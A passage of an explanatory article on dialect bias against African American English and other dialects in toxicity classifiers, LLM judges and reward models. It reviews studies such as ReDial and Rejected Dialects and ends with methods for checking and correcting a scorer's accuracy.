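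The experiment does show that the text alone often doesn't determine the label. The same words can be an insult from one speaker and a greeting from another, so a change of speakers can be a conditional shift.

Annotators' labels also vary with their beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Sap and others in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Choosing annotators for their expertise may not prevent dialect bias. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the datasets that Davidson and colleagues used, and the classifier trained on it still flagged dialect tweets as sexist almost twice as often.

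The problem persists in toxic-bert, a classifier that developers still use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as Standardized English on average. The ratio alone doesn't show how many posts a website would block, since scores of 0.01 and 0.018, for example, would both be far below any likely threshold.

### Language models as judges

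A general language model can judge toxicity from written instructions, without training on labelled tweets. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three small open models this way. It took statements from ToxiGen that people had rated for toxicity and used machine translation and rules to produce versions in 60 varieties of ten language groups. The English dialect versions came from Multi-VALUE. Each model scored every statement from 1 to 5.

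The team measured dialect consistency by comparing the judge's accuracy in the standard variety with its accuracy in each of m dialects:

C = 1 − (1/m) · Σ |accuracy in standard − accuracy in dialect|

The three models averaged 96.2% by this measure. For English they scored between 96.1% and 97.8%, so accuracy in a dialect differed from accuracy in Standardized English by 2 to 4 points on average. All three agreed with people most often in Standardized English.

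Accuracy can stay similar even when many answers change, as with the small Llama model's steady total on ReDial. If half of the statements were toxic, a judge that called everything harmless in Standardized English and everything toxic in a dialect would be right half the time in both, and so score 100% on this measure. This matters because the real judges agreed with people only about 49% of the time.

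These models date from 2024. More recent work on related questions gives other reasons for caution. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) examined which traits models associate with people who write in dialect. It compared dialect text with Standard German in which a program had altered about half of the words. For every trait except friendliness, all the models showed a stronger bias against the dialect than against the altered text. As with ReDial, unusual spelling isn't enough to explain the effect.

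*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges gave inconsistent verdicts on matching texts in different languages and did worst in languages with little training data. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges may favour text with low perplexity, which would put answers in African American English at a disadvantage.

Style can have a similar effect. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes judges that mistake length, politeness or emotional wording for quality. If a chatbot gives casual users shorter, more casual replies, such a judge could score those replies lower even when they are just as correct.

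### Reward models and African American English

A biased reward model can affect every chatbot that a developer trains with it. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 open reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Most give each reply a score directly. Five are chatbots that developers trained on preferences without a separate reward model, and their score for a reply y to a prompt x is

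r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the probability the chatbot gives the reply and π₀ is the probability before preference training.

The team used two sets of paired texts. Most of the work used 1,843 items from RewardBench, a test of reward models in which each prompt has a better and a worse reply. The team removed items with computer code, then applied ten grammatical rules from VALUE and ten rules that respell words to reflect pronunciation. In an earlier check of the respelling method on social media posts, speakers rated the preservation of meaning at 4.69 out of 5 but naturalness at 3.01.

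The other set contains 2,365 texts in African American English, mostly tweets, with human-written versions in Standardized English. These texts have no prompts, so the reward models scored them as replies to an empty prompt.

All 17 reward models predicted preferences less accurately when the prompts and replies were in the rule-generated dialect. A prediction is correct if the model gives the better reply the higher score. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 7 percentage points, 4 on average, and the fall was significant for 12 of the models.

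Part of this fall may occur because the rules change some replies more than others. In one item, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The better reply politely refuses, and the worse one is "1234". In the dialect version, the refusal mentions "deh owner of deh device", while "1234" is unchanged because it has no words to rewrite. One reward model then scored "1234" higher than the refusal. It may have failed to interpret the refusal correctly, or it may have penalized its unusual spellings.

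**Do they prefer Standardized English?** To compare models with different scoring scales, Mire and colleagues used Cohen's d, the average difference between two sets of scores in standard deviations. In the table, a positive value means Standardized English scored higher. The averages are simple means of the published values.

| Comparison | Range across models | Average | Models that significantly favour Standardized English |
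|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-made texts | 0.44 to 1.03 | 0.68 | 17 |
| Texts written by people | −0.65 to 0.34 | −0.07 | 6 |
| Replies to a prompt in dialect, rule-made | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.57 | 17 |
| Replies to a prompt in Standardized English, rule-made | 0.39 to 0.96 | 0.62 | 17 |

Every model shows the preference strongly on rule-made text, but not on text that people wrote. On the human-written text, nine models significantly favoured African American English and two had no clear preference. Mire and colleagues think this is partly because tweets with empty prompts are unlike the data that reward models learn from. But the rules also made mistakes, such as a reply containing the phrase "celebrate divusity and lift eat otha up". A low score for that reply isn't evidence of bias against any real dialect.

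Rewriting may itself lower scores. The original text is in Standardized English in RewardBench and in dialect in the tweets, and in both sets more models favoured the original. To separate these explanations, researchers could apply the rules to the Standardized English versions of the tweets and compare the results with what the speakers originally wrote. Both texts would then have the same topic and the same empty prompt.

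When only the dialect of the reply changed, every reward model gave the Standardized English version a higher score, even if the prompt was in African American English. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to avoid replying in African American English.

However, the preference was nearly as strong for dialect prompts (0.57) as for Standardized English prompts (0.62). The way the user wrote therefore had little effect, and this result is mostly the same general preference as before, measured on the same rule-made texts. Steering also may not always be wrong. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used Standardized English.

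### Dialect gaps through the training process

Yang used the corrected ReDial questions to look for dialect gaps at several stages of building a model. In nine base models, the average loss per token was 0.56 higher for the dialect questions, or a perplexity about 1.75 times as high.

Yang also calculated how each question would change a model's parameters if the model trained on it. The changes from two versions of the same question were less similar in direction (0.35 on average) than the changes from unrelated questions in Standardized English (0.57). Deleting 15% of the characters had about the same effect (0.36).

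Yang concludes that the dialect is harder for models to learn from. Another possible reason for the low figure is that unrelated questions in Standardized English share a lot of stock wording. The planning questions, for instance, all explain in the same words that some steps must come before others, but the dialect writers rephrased those instructions. Yang trained no models, so the study can't show at which stage the gap in accuracy arises.

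For the reward models, Yang used ten open ones with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each scored the same correct answer twice, after the question in Standardized English and after the question in African American English:

Δr = r(Standardized question, answer) − r(dialect question, answer)

The reward models did not uniformly penalise the dialect. Across the ten models, the average difference was +0.43 for programming, +0.04 for maths, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. The maths figure was not significant, and all the effects were small, with a Cohen's d of at most 0.25. Five models significantly favoured the Standardized English questions, three favoured the dialect questions and two showed no clear preference. One reward model built on a base version of Llama favoured Standardized English, while its counterpart built on the chatbot version favoured the dialect.

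Yang then scored single tokens that appeared in only one variety, as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Dialect-only tokens such as "lil" and "wanna" scored higher than Standardized English ones such as "Calculate" and "regardless", with an average d of 0.27. Yang infers that any penalty depends on context and not on individual words. But these tokens differ in meaning as well as dialect, and "Calculate" is an odd answer in any variety, so the result doesn't show that a reward model would prefer "lil" to "little".

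### Do the two studies conflict?

Mire and colleagues' test of steering measures whether a reply loses points for being in dialect, while Yang's measures whether a reply gets fewer points because the question was in dialect. A reward model could penalise dialect replies heavily and still give a reply the same score whether or not the question was in dialect.

The usual way of training a reward model also makes Yang's inconsistent results less surprising. The model learns from pairs of replies, A and B, to the same prompt x, and estimates the probability that people prefer A as

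P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Training uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. If the model added 1 point to every reply to one prompt, its predictions would be the same. Training therefore doesn't determine whether replies to a dialect question should score higher or lower than replies to its Standardized English version, and which version scores higher can easily change from task to task.

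Such a shift may also do little harm when a developer compares several replies to one question. Suppose a right answer scores 5 and a wrong one 3 after the Standardized English question, and they score 4 and 2 after the dialect question. Yang's Δr for the right answer is 1, but the reward model scores the right answer higher both times. It matters more whether the 2-point margin shrinks. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test comes closer to measuring this, though it uses rule-made text. Researchers could measure it more cleanly by scoring right and wrong answers to both versions of ReDial's questions.

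The source of the text may also explain part of the contrast. Both studies found mixed preferences for text that people wrote, and the strong, uniform preference appeared only with text generated by rules. Neither study scored replies that speakers had written in dialect to ordinary chatbot prompts. That comparison would best show how much of the preference applies to real dialect. Both studies also used open models, so their results may not hold for the private reward models behind commercial chatbots.

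### Choosing and checking a scorer

The safest approach is to use tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a number, or code that has to pass tests. The wording of the question doesn't affect the check, though the program can still reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. Programs can't check advice, summaries or judgements of rudeness this way, so people or models have to score them.

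Before using a model as a judge, researchers should test it on pairs of texts, one in dialect and one in Standardized English, that speakers of the dialect have written or approved. The dialect should appear in the same places as in the real test. If users write in dialect and the chatbot replies in Standardized English, only the question should differ within a pair. If the chatbot also replies in dialect, the replies should differ too. The pairs should include wrong answers, because otherwise a judge that accepts every answer would seem fair.

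Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by using questions written in both dialect and Standardized English. The chatbot answers the dialect version, but the judge sees the reply with the Standardized English version. The user's dialect then can't bias the judge, although dialect in the reply still can.

Researchers should also report the judge's errors separately for each group, as the table of toxicity classifiers does. If m is the measured accuracy, s the share of right answers the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts, the chatbot's true accuracy is

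t = (m − f) / (s − f)

For the dialect users in the opening example, this gives (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.80, the correct figure. To estimate s and f, people who understand the dialect have to mark a large sample of the answers themselves. If they check the judge on 100 right answers, the 85% estimate of s has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the corrected accuracy could be between about 73% and 88% even if f is known exactly. With 2,000 right answers, the range narrows to about 78% to 82%, which is still wider than the 3-point gap Yang found for GPT-5.5.
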